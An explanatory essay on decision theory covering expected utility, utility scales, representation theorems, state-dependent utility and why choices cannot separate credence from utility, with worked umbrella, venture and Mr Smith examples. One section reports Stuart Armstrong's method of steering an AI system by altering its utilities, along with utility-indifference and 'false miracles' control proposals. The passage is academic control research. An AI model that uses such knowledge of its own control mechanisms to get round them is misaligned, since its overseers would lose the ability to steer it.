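# Probability and utility in choice: when one can be traded for the other, and when the trade changes the decision

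## Credence, utility and the rule that combines them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, usually a person, should choose without knowing what the choice will lead to. Under its standard rule, the agent multiplies the value of each possible result of an option by how likely it considers that result, adds up the products, and picks the option with the largest sum. Because the rule uses only these products, an agent that thought an event likelier, and cared less about what happened in it, could get the same sums and so make the same choices. How far probability can be traded for value in this way depends on what the two kinds of number are and where they come from.

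The rule grew out of gambling. Thoma's *Decision Theory* recounts that Pascal and Fermat, in letters of 1654, discussed the idea that a gambler should maximise an average payout. An example Daniel Bernoulli gave in 1738, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, shows why money is the wrong thing to average. A lottery ticket has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man does well to buy it for 9,000 ducats, but a pauper does not. The average payout is 10,000 ducats for both men, so the difference must lie in what the money is worth to each. Bernoulli proposed averaging that worth instead, and decision theorists now call it utility.

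### States, acts and outcomes

A state is a way the world might be, in some respect the agent does not control. An act is one of the agent's options, and an outcome is what an act yields in a given state. Suppose someone going for a long walk has to decide whether to take an umbrella. The states are rain and no rain, and the acts are taking the umbrella and leaving it at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the rest of the example as follows.

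| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 4 |

The numbers at the head of the columns are credences. A credence is the agent's degree of belief that something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and credences obey the rules of probability. One consequence is that the credences of all the states, if these exclude one another and leave no possibility out, add up to 1. The numbers in the cells are utilities, which measure how much the agent values each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, with each state's credence as the weight:

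EU(A) = sum over all states s of P(s) × u(A, s)

Here P(s) is the credence in state s and u(A, s) is the utility of what act A yields in that state. Taking the umbrella gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

It is reasonable to use the same two credences for both acts because carrying an umbrella neither causes nor prevents rain. When an act is relevant to which state is true, the formula needs more care.

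Utility in this sense is broader than money, pleasure or welfare. It includes everything that motivates the agent, such as duty, love, terror and moral conviction. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* give the example of a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades. The outcome is very bad for her own welfare, but it has high utility for her because it is the one she wants most. The rule therefore does not specify what an agent's ends should be.

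### No natural zero and no natural unit

Suppose the walker adds 100 to every utility in the table. Taking the umbrella now scores 105, and leaving it scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 110 = 104. The gap is still 1 because the credences add up to 1, so each act gains exactly 100. If she instead multiplies every utility in the original table by 3, the scores become 15 and 12. The gap widens, but taking the umbrella still scores higher.

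In general, if a new utility function is u′ = a × u + b, with a greater than zero, then the new expected utility of every act A is a × EU(A) + b, so the acts keep their order. A negative a would reverse the order. The walker's choices fit all the scales with positive a equally well, so it is meaningless to ask whether an outcome "really" has utility 5, or whether one outcome is twice as good as another.

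Temperature scales used before the discovery of absolute zero work the same way. Twenty degrees Celsius is double ten, whereas the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. But the ratio between two differences in temperature is the same on both scales.

Comparisons of utility differences also survive a change of scale, and an agent's choices depend on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this dependence by changing the walker's utilities to 2 for wet, 4 for dry and encumbered, and 8 for dry and free, which keeps their order but alters their spacing. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice changes from taking it to leaving it.

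Rescaling the utilities so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1 shows why. Being dry but encumbered then has a utility of 1/2 with the first set of numbers and 1/3 with the second. Leaving the umbrella at home gives a 0.4 chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, so it is better than taking the umbrella exactly when being dry but encumbered has a utility below 0.4. The walker is therefore comparing a credence with a ratio of utility differences. An onlooker who sees only that she took the umbrella can infer that the ratio was at least as large as the credence, but not what either number was.

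Because the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, a 10 on one person's scale also can't be compared with a 10 on another's without some further assumption. Two people may rank three holidays the same way, and even accept the same gambles among them, so that the same utility function can describe both, while one is thrilled by the best holiday and the other thinks it the least bad of a poor selection.

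### From preferences to numbers

In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists doubted that numerical utilities made sense. They held that people's choices are the only secure evidence of what people value, and choices seem to show only the order of people's preferences. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8. If only the order of utilities were real, the rule could recommend either act in the umbrella example, depending on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

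We can measure an agent's utilities by looking at choices among risky options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with an agent who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination. If we give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, we can find Bangkok's utility by offering a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two, then adjusting the lottery until the agent is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, the lottery has an expected utility of 3/4, and so Bangkok does too. If we had started with 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok's utility would be 4, which is again three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

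This method takes the chances in the lottery as known. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had described in 1926 how to recover credences and utilities together, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out his procedure. He first looks for a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to the agent, such as "the number of stars is even". Suppose she prefers prize A to prize B, but is indifferent between a bet that gives her A if the number is even and B if it is odd, and a bet with the prizes swapped. Then her credence in the proposition must be one half. Ramsey can now use the proposition like a fair coin to measure her utilities for all the prizes.

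Once he has measured the walker's utilities, he uses them to find her other credences. Suppose she is indifferent between a sure prize of utility 6 and a gamble that gives a prize of utility 10 if it rains and one of utility 0 if it does not. The gamble's expected utility is 10 times her credence in rain. Because she is indifferent, this must equal 6, so her credence in rain is 0.6. The calculation assumes that each prize is worth as much to her in rain as in dry weather.

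All of this requires the agent's preferences to be coherent. A representation theorem states conditions on preferences and proves that, for any agent who meets them, there is a credence function and a utility function that together yield expected utilities ranking the options exactly as the agent does. Some conditions are plausible as demands of reason, such as transitivity: an agent who ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, must not rank A above C. Someone who violated it might swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to get A back, ending up with what she started with but less money. Other conditions are there mainly to make the proof work. Ramsey, for example, assumes that the agent has a proposition of the kind he looks for, and it is hard to see why a rational person must have one.

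The three theorems that matter most for what follows differ in what they take as given. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences among lotteries whose probabilities are given. Their theorem yields only a utility function, unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

In 1954, Leonard Savage started with preferences among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state, without assuming any probabilities. From preferences that meet his conditions, he derived a single credence function and a utility function whose zero and unit can be chosen freely. His conditions include the assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state.

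In 1965, Richard Jeffrey treated acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, so an agent has both a credence in each and a preference about whether it is true. The theorem behind his theory, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved, constrains credences less than Savage's does, since different credence functions can fit the same preferences.

Each theorem shows that some pair of probability and utility functions fits the agent's preferences, but decision theorists disagree about whether anything in the agent's mind corresponds to that pair. Realists, as Thoma uses the term, take utility to be a psychological quantity such as strength of desire, and usually take the probabilities to be literal degrees of belief. Constructivists regard both functions as a convenient way of writing down preferences. The two views therefore interpret trades between probability and utility differently. If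 two different pairs generate the same preferences, a constructivist treats them as two descriptions of one agent. A realist can say that at most one of the descriptions is true, but must then explain what makes it true.

### Changing credences on evidence

Credences also change as evidence comes in. The standard method is conditioning, or updating by Bayes' rule, which reweights each state by how likely it made the evidence:

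P(s given e) = P(s) × P(e given s) / P(e)

Suppose the walker looks out of the window and sees a clear sky. She thinks that 20 per cent of rainy days and 60 per cent of dry days start with a sky this clear. Before she looked, her credence in rain was 0.6, so her credence in a clear morning followed by rain was 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and her credence in a clear morning followed by a dry day was 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Her credence in a clear morning was the sum of these, 0.36. Now that she has seen one, her credence in rain is 0.12 divided by 0.36, or one third.

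Bayes' rule updates only her probabilities, so her utilities are the same as in the original table. Taking the umbrella still has an expected utility of 5, but leaving it at home now has an expected utility of 2/3 × 10, or about 6.7, so she should leave it.

### Two funders

A person's choices can change because of new evidence or a change in values. The online post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two billionaires, April and Autumn, who give their money to charity. Both used to think that research on AI alignment, the effort to make advanced AI systems act as people intend, had a 0.001 per cent chance of working, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. The expected benefit was therefore 100,000 lives, and both judged that their money would do more good at a malaria charity.

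Later both switch to alignment research. April now thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of working, and values success as much as she did before. Autumn still puts the chance at 0.001 per cent, but moral arguments about the importance of the distant future have persuaded her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Each woman has raised one factor ten-thousandfold and now calculates an expected value of 1 billion lives, so they make the same grants.

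April and Autumn each measure success against saving a single life, so the claim that Autumn values success more is about the spacing of utilities within her own scale. The example therefore does not need a unit of utility common to both people.

April and Autumn fund the same research, April because she thinks it is likelier to succeed and Autumn because she values success more. According to the post, behaviour alone cannot tell them apart. That is true of their grants, but one shared decision is weak evidence for a claim about behaviour in general. A cash bet on whether the research will work seems like a better test, since April should accept odds that Autumn would refuse. But taking a bet is also a choice, and the utility of the money it pays may differ depending on whether the research works. It remains open whether any choice would show a difference between them.

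## Why choices reveal only credence times utility

Even a cash bet on alignment research may not distinguish April from Autumn. April puts the odds of success at 1 to 9, and Autumn puts them at 1 to 99,999. Suppose, though, that Autumn values a dollar 11,111 times as much if the research works as she does if it fails. Her longer odds and higher valuation then cancel out, so she accepts exactly the same bets as April. The same cancellation is possible for any agent that maximises expected utility and cannot influence which state is true.

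### Rescaling state by state

Call a credence function together with a utility function a pair. Suppose an agent's choices fit the pair p and u, and there are finitely many states. We can replace p with almost any other credence function q, provided that q gives positive credence to every state that p does. To make up for the change, we let the utility of an outcome x depend on the state s in which the agent receives it:

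u′(s, x) = (p(s) / q(s)) × u(x)

If q makes a state twice as likely as p did, everything that happens in that state is now worth half as much. Take any act A, and write A(s) for its outcome in state s. Its expected utility under the new pair is:

sum over all states s of q(s) × u′(s, A(s))
= sum over all states s of q(s) × (p(s) / q(s)) × u(A(s))
= sum over all states s of p(s) × u(A(s))

The last line is the act's expected utility under the old pair. Since q(s) cancels in every term for every act, the two pairs rank all acts in the same order. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives this proof and points out that q can even assign the same credence to every state. The old differences in credence between states then appear only in the new utilities.

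We will call this change of description statewise rescaling. The restriction on q matters because an agent with no credence in a state ignores what happens there, whatever finite utilities it assigns. Rescaling still works if p gives a state zero credence and q does not. The factor p(s)/q(s) is then zero, so every outcome in that state gets the same utility and the agent still has no reason to care which one it receives.

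No further condition on the agent's preferences among acts could show which pair is correct, because both pairs produce the same preferences. Savage excludes the rescaled pairs by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state, but *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* argues that this assumption does not follow from his axioms.

Ramsey's method for measuring credences has the same gap. If an agent betting on whether the number of stars is even or odd doesn't mind swapping the prizes, Ramsey concludes that her credence in an even number is one half. Baccelli shows that a credence of one third also fits, if every prize is worth 3/2 times its usual utility when the number is even and 3/4 times when it is odd, because 1/3 × 3/2 and 2/3 × 3/4 both equal one half.

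Ramsey requires that the agent not care whether the number of stars is even, but this condition doesn't separate her credences from her utilities. She could meet it and still get twice as much utility from any prize when the number is even. That would be very strange psychology, which is a good reason to doubt the description, but her bets don't rule it out.

The two pairs have the same product of credence and utility, since p(s) × u(x) equals q(s) × u′(s, x). But choices do not fully determine this product. According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-Dependent Utilities*, we can also add a different constant to the utilities in each state without changing any choices. If we add 100 to both of the walker's utilities for rain, the expected utility of each act rises by 0.6 × 100 = 60, so she still takes the umbrella, although she would now be much happier to see it rain. The constant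 would affect her choices only if she could influence the weather.

### A venture and a safe option

A commenter under *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* asks why people can't use the wrong probabilities in real life. The commenter would be more comfortable thinking that a start-up idea had a 90 per cent chance of making $1 billion than a 10 per cent chance of making $9 billion. Someone objects in a reply that money means little to anyone after the first $10 million or so, which would make the 90 per cent chance far more valuable. The numbers below are utilities rather than dollars, which avoids this complication.

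A founder can choose a venture, worth 9 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, or a safe option worth 1 in either case. Her credence in success is 0.1. The venture has an expected utility of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so she should take the safe option.

If her credence in success changes to 0.9, the factor for success is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and the factor for failure is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The venture's prize falls from 9 to 1. The safe option is worth 1/9 if the venture succeeds and 9 if it fails, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1. The table also includes the uniform credence function.

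| Credence in success | Venture, if success / if failure | Safe option, if success / if failure | Expected utility, venture / safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0.9 / 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.8 | 0.9 / 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 / 0 | 1/9 / 9 | 0.9 / 1 |

The founder has to rescale the utilities in every state. If she rescaled only the utilities for success, the safe option would score 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, and she would choose the venture by mistake.

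She also has to rescale every act. The commenter rescales only the venture, which happens to give the right answer here because the other option is worth 1 in every state and so has an expected utility of 1 under any credences. But suppose the founder could instead bet against the venture, on terms worth 2 if it fails and nothing if it succeeds. With her original credences, the bet has an expected utility of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, the highest of the three options. With a credence of 0.9 in success and no rescaling, its expected utility appears to be 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, the lowest of the three. The correct rescaling raises the bet's utility in failure to 18, which brings its expected utility back to 0.1 × 18 = 1.8.

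So the founder can hold the comfortable belief that failure is unlikely, but only if she treats anything she receives in that case as mattering 81 times as much as the same thing would if the venture succeeded. This holds before she gets any evidence about the venture, and the analysis needs more care once she does.

### Doubling the odds of an event

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, uses the same cancellation for a practical purpose in *Utility vs Probability*. He wants an AI system to act as if some event X were more likely than the system believes. To do this, he changes the system's utilities and leaves its credences alone. He thinks giving it a false belief would be dangerous, partly because the belief may not be stable.

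Armstrong assumes that the system cannot affect whether X happens. Suppose it is comparing two acts, and write D(X) for how much better the first act is than the second if X happens. The overall advantage of the first act is:

P(X) × D(X) + P(not X) × D(not X)

If we double the odds of X, the new advantage is:

(2 × P(X) × D(X) + P(not X) × D(not X)) / (2 × P(X) + P(not X))

The division makes the new credences add up to 1. If we instead keep the old credences and double every utility in the case where X happens, D(X) doubles and the result is the numerator of the fraction. The denominator is positive and the same for every pair of acts, so it never changes which act is better.

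For the founder, the venture is 8 units of utility better than the safe option if it succeeds and 1 worse if it fails. With a credence of 0.1 in success, its overall advantage is 0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.1. Doubling the odds of success from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9 raises the credence to 2/11 and the advantage to 7/11, or about 0.64, so she would switch to the venture. Doubling the utilities in success instead gives an advantage of 0.1 × 16 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.7, so she would also switch. Dividing 0.7 by 2 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.1 gives the same 0.64 as doubling the odds.

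Halving all utilities where X does not happen has the same effect as doubling them where it does. Setting all utilities to zero where X does not happen makes the system act as if X were certain. Two earlier proposals for controlling AI systems, which Armstrong calls utility indifference and false miracles, work this way. He adds that the method depends on the system having no influence over X, because otherwise the choice of which outcome has utility zero before we multiply affects what the system does.

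### Why changing beliefs is less powerful than changing values

Armstrong's method changes utilities to reproduce the effect of a change in belief. A commenter on his post asks whether the reverse is also possible. The commenter imagines an agent that does not know which of several possible worlds it is in, makes an observation, and then chooses between two actions. For each world, we can multiply the agent's prior credence by how much better the first action is than the second in that world. These products determine what the agent will do after any observation, so two agents with the same product for every world behave alike, even if their credences and utilities differ.

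A change in belief can sometimes have the same effect on a choice as a change in utility. The walker left her umbrella at home once her utilities for wet, encumbered and free changed from 0, 5 and 10 to 2, 4 and 8. With the new utilities, taking the umbrella is 2 better in rain and 4 worse in dry weather. Her credence in rain is 0.6, so the product in favour of taking it is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the product against is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, a ratio of 3 to 4. With the original utilities, taking the umbrella is 5 better in rain and 5 worse in dry weather, so lowering her credence in rain from 0.6 to 3/7 would give the same ratio and the same decision.

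But suppose the walker comes to enjoy getting wet, so that being wet has utility 8 and being dry and encumbered still has utility 5. A hotel offers to lend her an umbrella if she agrees to carry it when it rains and leave it behind otherwise. She refuses, because accepting would only make rainy days worse. With her original tastes, no credence in rain would have led her to refuse, because she would have accepted at any positive credence and been indifferent at zero.

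The commenter's explanation is that a credence cannot be negative, so changing it affects how much the comparison between two acts in a given state counts overall, but not which act is better in that state. Credences also can't alter the relative spacing of three or more outcomes within a state, because changing a credence multiplies all the differences in that state by the same factor.

A reply to the post about April and Autumn claims that any behaviour is consistent with any beliefs, given sufficiently convoluted values. Statewise rescaling supports this claim for agents that maximise expected utility, as long as their beliefs do not rule out a state that matters to their choices. However, some behaviour is inconsistent with some values, whatever the agent believes. For example, if we know the walker hates getting wet, no belief about the weather explains why she turned down the hotel's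 offer.

### When utility depends only on the outcome

Armstrong lets the utility of a result depend on whether X happened. The commenter attaches utility to outcomes alone, so winning a prize is worth the same in every possible world. Changing utilities no longer reproduces every change in belief under this restriction.

Suppose someone must bet on one side of a coin, and the only outcomes are winning, with utility 1, and losing, with utility 0. Her credence in heads is 0.6, so she bets on heads. If her credence fell to 0.4, she would bet on tails. Could we also get her to bet on tails by keeping her credence at 0.6 and changing the two utilities?

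If she values winning more than losing, she bets on heads, the side she thinks likelier. If she values losing more, she bets on tails, but she would also choose a certain loss over a certain win, which no change in her beliefs about the coin would make her do. If she values the two equally, she doesn't care how she bets. So no choice of utilities works.

Suppose the prize for a winning bet on heads is a book, and the prize for a winning bet on tails is a record. Suppose also that the book has utility 2/3, the record 3/2 and losing 0. For someone with a credence of 0.6 in heads, a bet on heads is worth 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 and a bet on tails is worth 0.4 × 3/2 = 0.6. Someone who valued both prizes at 1 and had a credence of 0.4 in heads would give the bets the same two values.

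In general, suppose there are n worlds and m outcomes, and the choice of action makes a difference in every world. To reproduce an arbitrary change in belief, the advantage of one action over the other has to change by a specified factor in each world, which gives n equations. The unknowns are the m utilities, but adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing, so only m − 1 are free. There must therefore be more outcomes than worlds. Even then, if each action has the same effects in two of the worlds, no utility function can change the advantage by different factors in those two worlds.

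The commenter uses a matrix with one row for each world and one column for each outcome. Each entry is how much the choice of action changes the probability of that outcome in that world. The comment correctly requires this matrix to have a right inverse, which means that the equations have a solution whatever factors we specify. No matrix with more rows than columns has a right inverse, so the requirement fails whenever there are more worlds than outcomes. The commenter mistakenly expects it to hold in most practical cases because there will be more worlds than outcomes.

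The error reverses the practical conclusion. If there are few outcomes and each is worth the same in every world, choices can reveal a good deal about credences. The coin example has two outcomes, and if we know the bettor prefers winning, we can infer from her choices which side she thinks is more likely.

Even so, separating the two may take a great deal of data. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methodological paper that uses language models as an example, fits a statistical model to choices under uncertainty. The model has a single set of utilities with a fixed zero and unit, and the paper does not claim that belief and utility are impossible to distinguish. It tests the method by parameter recovery, which means generating artificial choices from known parameter values and checking whether the fitting procedure finds those values. The estimates of both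 beliefs and utilities were very uncertain, and their errors were correlated, although the procedure estimated another parameter precisely. A model with somewhat wrong beliefs and correspondingly wrong utilities fitted the choices nearly as well as the true one.

### Rubin's theorem

The statewise rescaling argument assumes an agent has a credence function and a utility function, then shows that other pairs fit the agent's choices equally well. The American statistician Herman Rubin started with choices alone and asked how much of that structure an agent must have to choose rationally. According to *Conversations with Herman Rubin* (Bock, 2004), Rubin found the central result in 1947, while economists in Chicago were trying to extend von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to unknown states. He published it in 1987 in a paper whose title refers to "the non-separability of utility from prior",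 where a prior is an agent's credence function before the agent sees the evidence.

Wechsler (1991), in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*, explains that Rubin made his axioms as weak as he could because he wanted a consistent alternative to Bayesian decision theory. Rubin assumes a rule that picks a choice from any set of actions, without assuming that the agent can rank them. The agent may also randomise among the actions in the set. One axiom requires the rule to give an answer for any set of up to three actions. Another covers the removal of options that the agent was not going to choose. A third, which Rubin calls "nature isn't against you", requires an agent facing several problems, one of which chance will select, to choose in each as if it were the only one. He adds two technical axioms about infinite sets and continuity.

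These axioms give the agent a utility function for its actions in each known state. A further axiom, equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle, connects those utilities to choices made when the state is unknown. Under the sure-thing principle, an agent that would prefer one act to another if it knew an event occurs, and also if it knew the event doesn't occur, must prefer that act when it doesn't know which is true. Rubin proves that the utility of an action in an unknown state is then a weighted sum of its utilities in the known states. With infinitely many states, the sum becomes an integral, and Rubin (2011) states the result in that form in *Prior Bayes*.

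The weights need not be credences. Choices in a known state determine the utility function for that state only up to its zero and unit, so we can choose each state's unit independently. If we choose a larger unit for one state, its utilities get smaller, and its weight has to grow to compensate.

The walker illustrates the difficulty. We can measure her utility separately in each kind of weather, giving the better act 1 and the worse act 0. With her original utilities, the weights are 0.6 × 5 = 3 for rain and 0.4 × 5 = 2 for dry weather. With the utilities 2, 4 and 8, they are 1.2 and 1.6. An observer who divided these weights by their total would get 3/7 for rain and 4/7 for dry weather. These numbers obey the rules of probability, but her credence in rain is still 0.6.

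Rubin compares the step from a known state to an unknown one with the step from one person to a group. People have no common unit of utility, so a group that adds up its members' utilities must decide how much weight each member gets. In his system, an agent's utilities for different states have no common unit either.

The rescaling proof shows that observers can't tell from an agent's choices which credence function it has. Rubin's result adds that the agent doesn't need a definite credence function to choose coherently, because in his system it can satisfy every axiom without any division of the weights into credence and utility. Wechsler quotes Rubin's conclusion that coherent behaviour does not require a separation "in order to remain Bayesian". The theorem does assume one kind of probability, because the agent needs something like a roulette wheel to randomise with, and Wechsler reports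 that some theorists object to this. But the wheel's probabilities are not credences in the states, so they don't help to separate credence in a state from utility in that state.

The result also matters for statistics, where a loss function measures how bad each possible error is and so serves as utility with the sign reversed. A Bayesian decision depends only on the product of the prior, the loss and the likelihood (how probable each state makes the data). Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, call Rubin's point "unfortunately ignored" and conclude that statisticians who want to know how far a decision depends on their assumptions should question the loss function and the likelihood as well as the prior.

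Wechsler notes that a theorist could add axioms to Rubin's system that separate utility from credence. But an axiom only about preferences among acts could not separate them, because every statewise rescaling of the credence-utility pair would satisfy it as well as the original pair does. The theorist would have to assume something about utility itself, or use evidence other than choices among acts whose states the agent cannot influence.

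## Assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state

Savage assumed that a prize has the same utility in every state. Two of his axioms make the agent's preferences among prizes the same in every state, but the assumption is stronger than those axioms.

### How bets become credences

Savage treats a choice between bets as evidence of which event the agent thinks is more likely. Suppose the walker must choose between a bet that wins her a bottle of wine if it rains and a bet that wins her the same bottle if her bus is late. If she picks the bet on rain, Savage infers that she thinks rain is more likely than a late bus.

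This inference would fail if she liked wine in general but hated it on rainy days, because she would then refuse the bet on rain however likely she thought rain was. Savage's third axiom, P3, excludes such cases. It applies to two acts that have the same results unless some event E occurs, in which case one yields prize x and the other yields prize y. P3 requires an agent who prefers x to y to prefer the act that yields x, unless E is null, meaning that she does not care what she gets if E occurs.

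The inference would also fail if her choice of event changed with the prize. If the prize were a bottle of wine, she might bet on rain, but if it were a holiday, she might bet that the bus will be late. We could not then tell which event she thought more likely. Axiom P4 requires her to favour the same event whatever the prize, as long as she prefers winning to losing.

With these axioms and some others, the agent's bets rank all events by likelihood. To get numbers from this ranking, Savage assumes that the agent can divide the states as finely as necessary. Suppose a coin will be tossed ten times, and the walker has no preference about which of the 1,024 possible sequences to bet on. If she would rather bet on rain than on any 614 of them, but would rather bet on any 615 of them than on rain, her credence in rain is between 0.5996 and 0.6006. More tosses would narrow the range toward a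 single number.

But this number is her credence only if the wine gives her the same utility in rain as in dry weather. Suppose every prize is worth twice as much to her when it rains. She still ranks the prizes the same way in both kinds of weather, as P3 requires. Because the doubling applies to every prize, changing the prize does not change which event she favours, so P4 holds too. The same is true of any other rescaling of her utilities by state, since none of them changes her preferences. Savage's theorem shows that only one credence function fits her preferences when combined with a state-independent utility function, but it does not show that her utility is state-independent.

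### Mr Smith's bets

*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987) illustrates the difficulty with the case of a Mr Smith, whose wife faces a dangerous operation. The economist Jacques Drèze first published the letter in a book of his own essays.

In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) develops the case. Mrs Smith will either die in the operation or be cured for good. Her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so she wants his opinion of her chances and asks a decision theorist to infer it from his bets. Whether this works depends on how Mr Smith would value money if his wife died. Baccelli considers four possibilities, and assumes in each that $x has utility x if she lives.

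| If she dies, Mr Smith will be | Utility of $x if she dies | His credence that she lives | Result of Savage's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | √x | 1/2 | P4 fails, so there is no consistent order of likelihood |
| ascetic | −x | 2/3 | P3 fails, and her death ranks below an impossible event |
| devastated | the same for every x | 1/2 | credence of 1 that she lives |
| downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | credence of 2/3 that she lives |

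The cautious husband would take fewer risks without his wife's support. He can bet either that she dies, or that she lives and a particular one of five lottery balls comes up. His credences in these events are 0.5 and 0.1. If the prize is $100, the bets have expected utilities of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the second. If the prize is $9, they have expected utilities of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so he prefers the first. His preferences violate P4, although he has definite credences and maximises expected utility. Baccelli concludes that P4 is not a requirement of rationality, because it is not irrational to be more averse to risk in one state than in another.

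If the woman having the operation died, the ascetic would give up worldly things, and money would only be a burden to him. Before he knows the outcome, he still prefers more money to less, because he thinks she will probably live. But he would rather have a bet on an impossible event, which never pays, than one that pays a dollar if she dies.

The devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so the decision theorist can't detect a problem by looking for a violation. The devastated husband does not care what he receives if his wife dies, so her death is a null event and Savage's method assigns it a credence of zero. Mrs Smith would be told that her husband, an expert, was certain she would live, when he thinks her chances are even. The downhearted husband also thinks her chances are even, but winnings are worth half as much to him if she dies, so he bets like someone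 who thinks she is twice as likely to live as to die.

The bets are a better guide to what the downhearted husband wants than to what he believes, because rescaling the utilities in a state does not change the relative spacing of its prizes. The bets show that within each state, whether his wife lives or dies, each extra dollar adds as much utility as the last. Baccelli argues in *Expected Utility in 3D* (2021) that most decision theorists want a measure of utility to capture only this relative spacing, so the choices essentially identify the agent's desires but leave its beliefs almost wholly open.

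### Savage's reply

Savage answered that Aumann had described the prizes incompletely. Mr Smith receives either $50 with his wife dead or $50 with his wife alive. These are different prizes, so their utilities can differ without violating P3 or P4.

It is natural to include the survival of Mr Smith's wife in the description of the outcome, because that description should include whatever the agent cares about, and he cares about her far more than about $50. Baccelli notes that philosophers are often sympathetic to this answer. However, it is awkward in Savage's theory, which requires the agent to have preferences among all acts, where an act is any assignment of prizes to states. One of these acts yields "$50 and his wife has lived" in every state, including the states where she has died.

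Such acts are common. Suppose Mr Smith's wife is either alive or dead, and he can receive either nothing or $50. There are then two states and four of Savage's enlarged prizes, because each prize specifies both the money and whether she is alive. An act assigns one prize to each state, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 acts. An act is possible only if each prize matches its state on whether she is alive. This leaves two prizes for each state, so 2 × 2 = 4 acts are possible and the other 12 are contradictory.

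Savage cannot drop the contradictory acts. In the four that remain, no prize occurs in more than one state, so assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state places no constraint on the utilities. We could rescale all the utilities in the state where she dies and adjust Mr Smith's credences to match, without changing his preferences among these acts. Only the contradictory acts would therefore fix his credences, and nobody can offer him those acts.

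Baccelli also objects that, if this reply lets us always include the state in the prize, no preference could ever count as state-dependent and no agent could fail to meet P3 or P4. Yet state-dependence is a useful idea for economists who study insurance, who often assume that the value of money depends on a person's health.

Another defence of state-independence is that it is the simplest assumption and predicts behaviour as well as any other. Baccelli accepts that it predicts Mr Smith's choices correctly whenever the axioms hold. But a simplifying assumption is usually justified as an approximation that observation could correct, and no choice Mr Smith makes could show that this one is inaccurate. Correct predictions also don't tell Mrs Smith what her husband believes, which is what she wants to know.

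### Dollars and euros

The assumption is hard to apply even when nobody's life is at stake, because it may be unclear which prizes stay the same from state to state. Schervish and colleagues point out that Savage's credence function is unique only relative to a choice of what counts as a constant outcome. Their example is two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the state.

Suppose a euro will buy either one dollar (state A) or two dollars (state B). A trader has no preference between receiving $100 in state A and $100 in state B. If a dollar has the same utility in both states, her credence in each is one half.

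Now suppose the prizes are in euros. €100 in state A and €50 in state B are each worth $100, so she has no preference between €100 if A is true and €50 if B is true. If her utility is proportional to the amount of money she receives, and a euro has the same utility in both states, then 100 times her credence in A equals 50 times her credence in B, so her credences are 1/3 in A and 2/3 in B. Savage's axioms hold in either currency and the trader makes the same choices, but the credence we infer she has that the euro will be strong rises from one half to two thirds.

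The example needs some such assumption about her utility. If her utility were the logarithm of the amount, the better exchange rate would add the same constant to the utility of every euro prize in B. Calculating in either currency would then give credences of one half.

The arithmetic is the same as in the objection to Ramsey's method, but that objection relied on the strange assumption that a prize is worth twice as much to someone if the number of stars is even. Someone who keeps her accounts in euros does value a dollar twice as much in state A as in state B.

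Even the currency a trader spends may not be worth the same to her in every state, because prices can also depend on the state. If she lives in the United States, a constant number of dollars may pay for a constant amount of rent, but she may also buy some things from Europe, so we would have to decide which collection of goods is constant. Schervish and colleagues allow that the right choice of currency is sometimes clear, but hold that many cases have several candidates.

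Savage had discussed a related problem in 1954. Nobody can describe the world in full detail, so an agent must use a simplified model, which Savage calls a small world. A prize in a small world is an act in a more detailed one, because its value depends on facts that the model leaves out. If the more detailed description is in dollars, a prize of €100 is an act that yields $100 in state A and $200 in state B. The trader's preferences among acts with euro prizes satisfy all the axioms, but the credence in B derived from them is 2/3, rather than the 1/2 derived from the detailed description.

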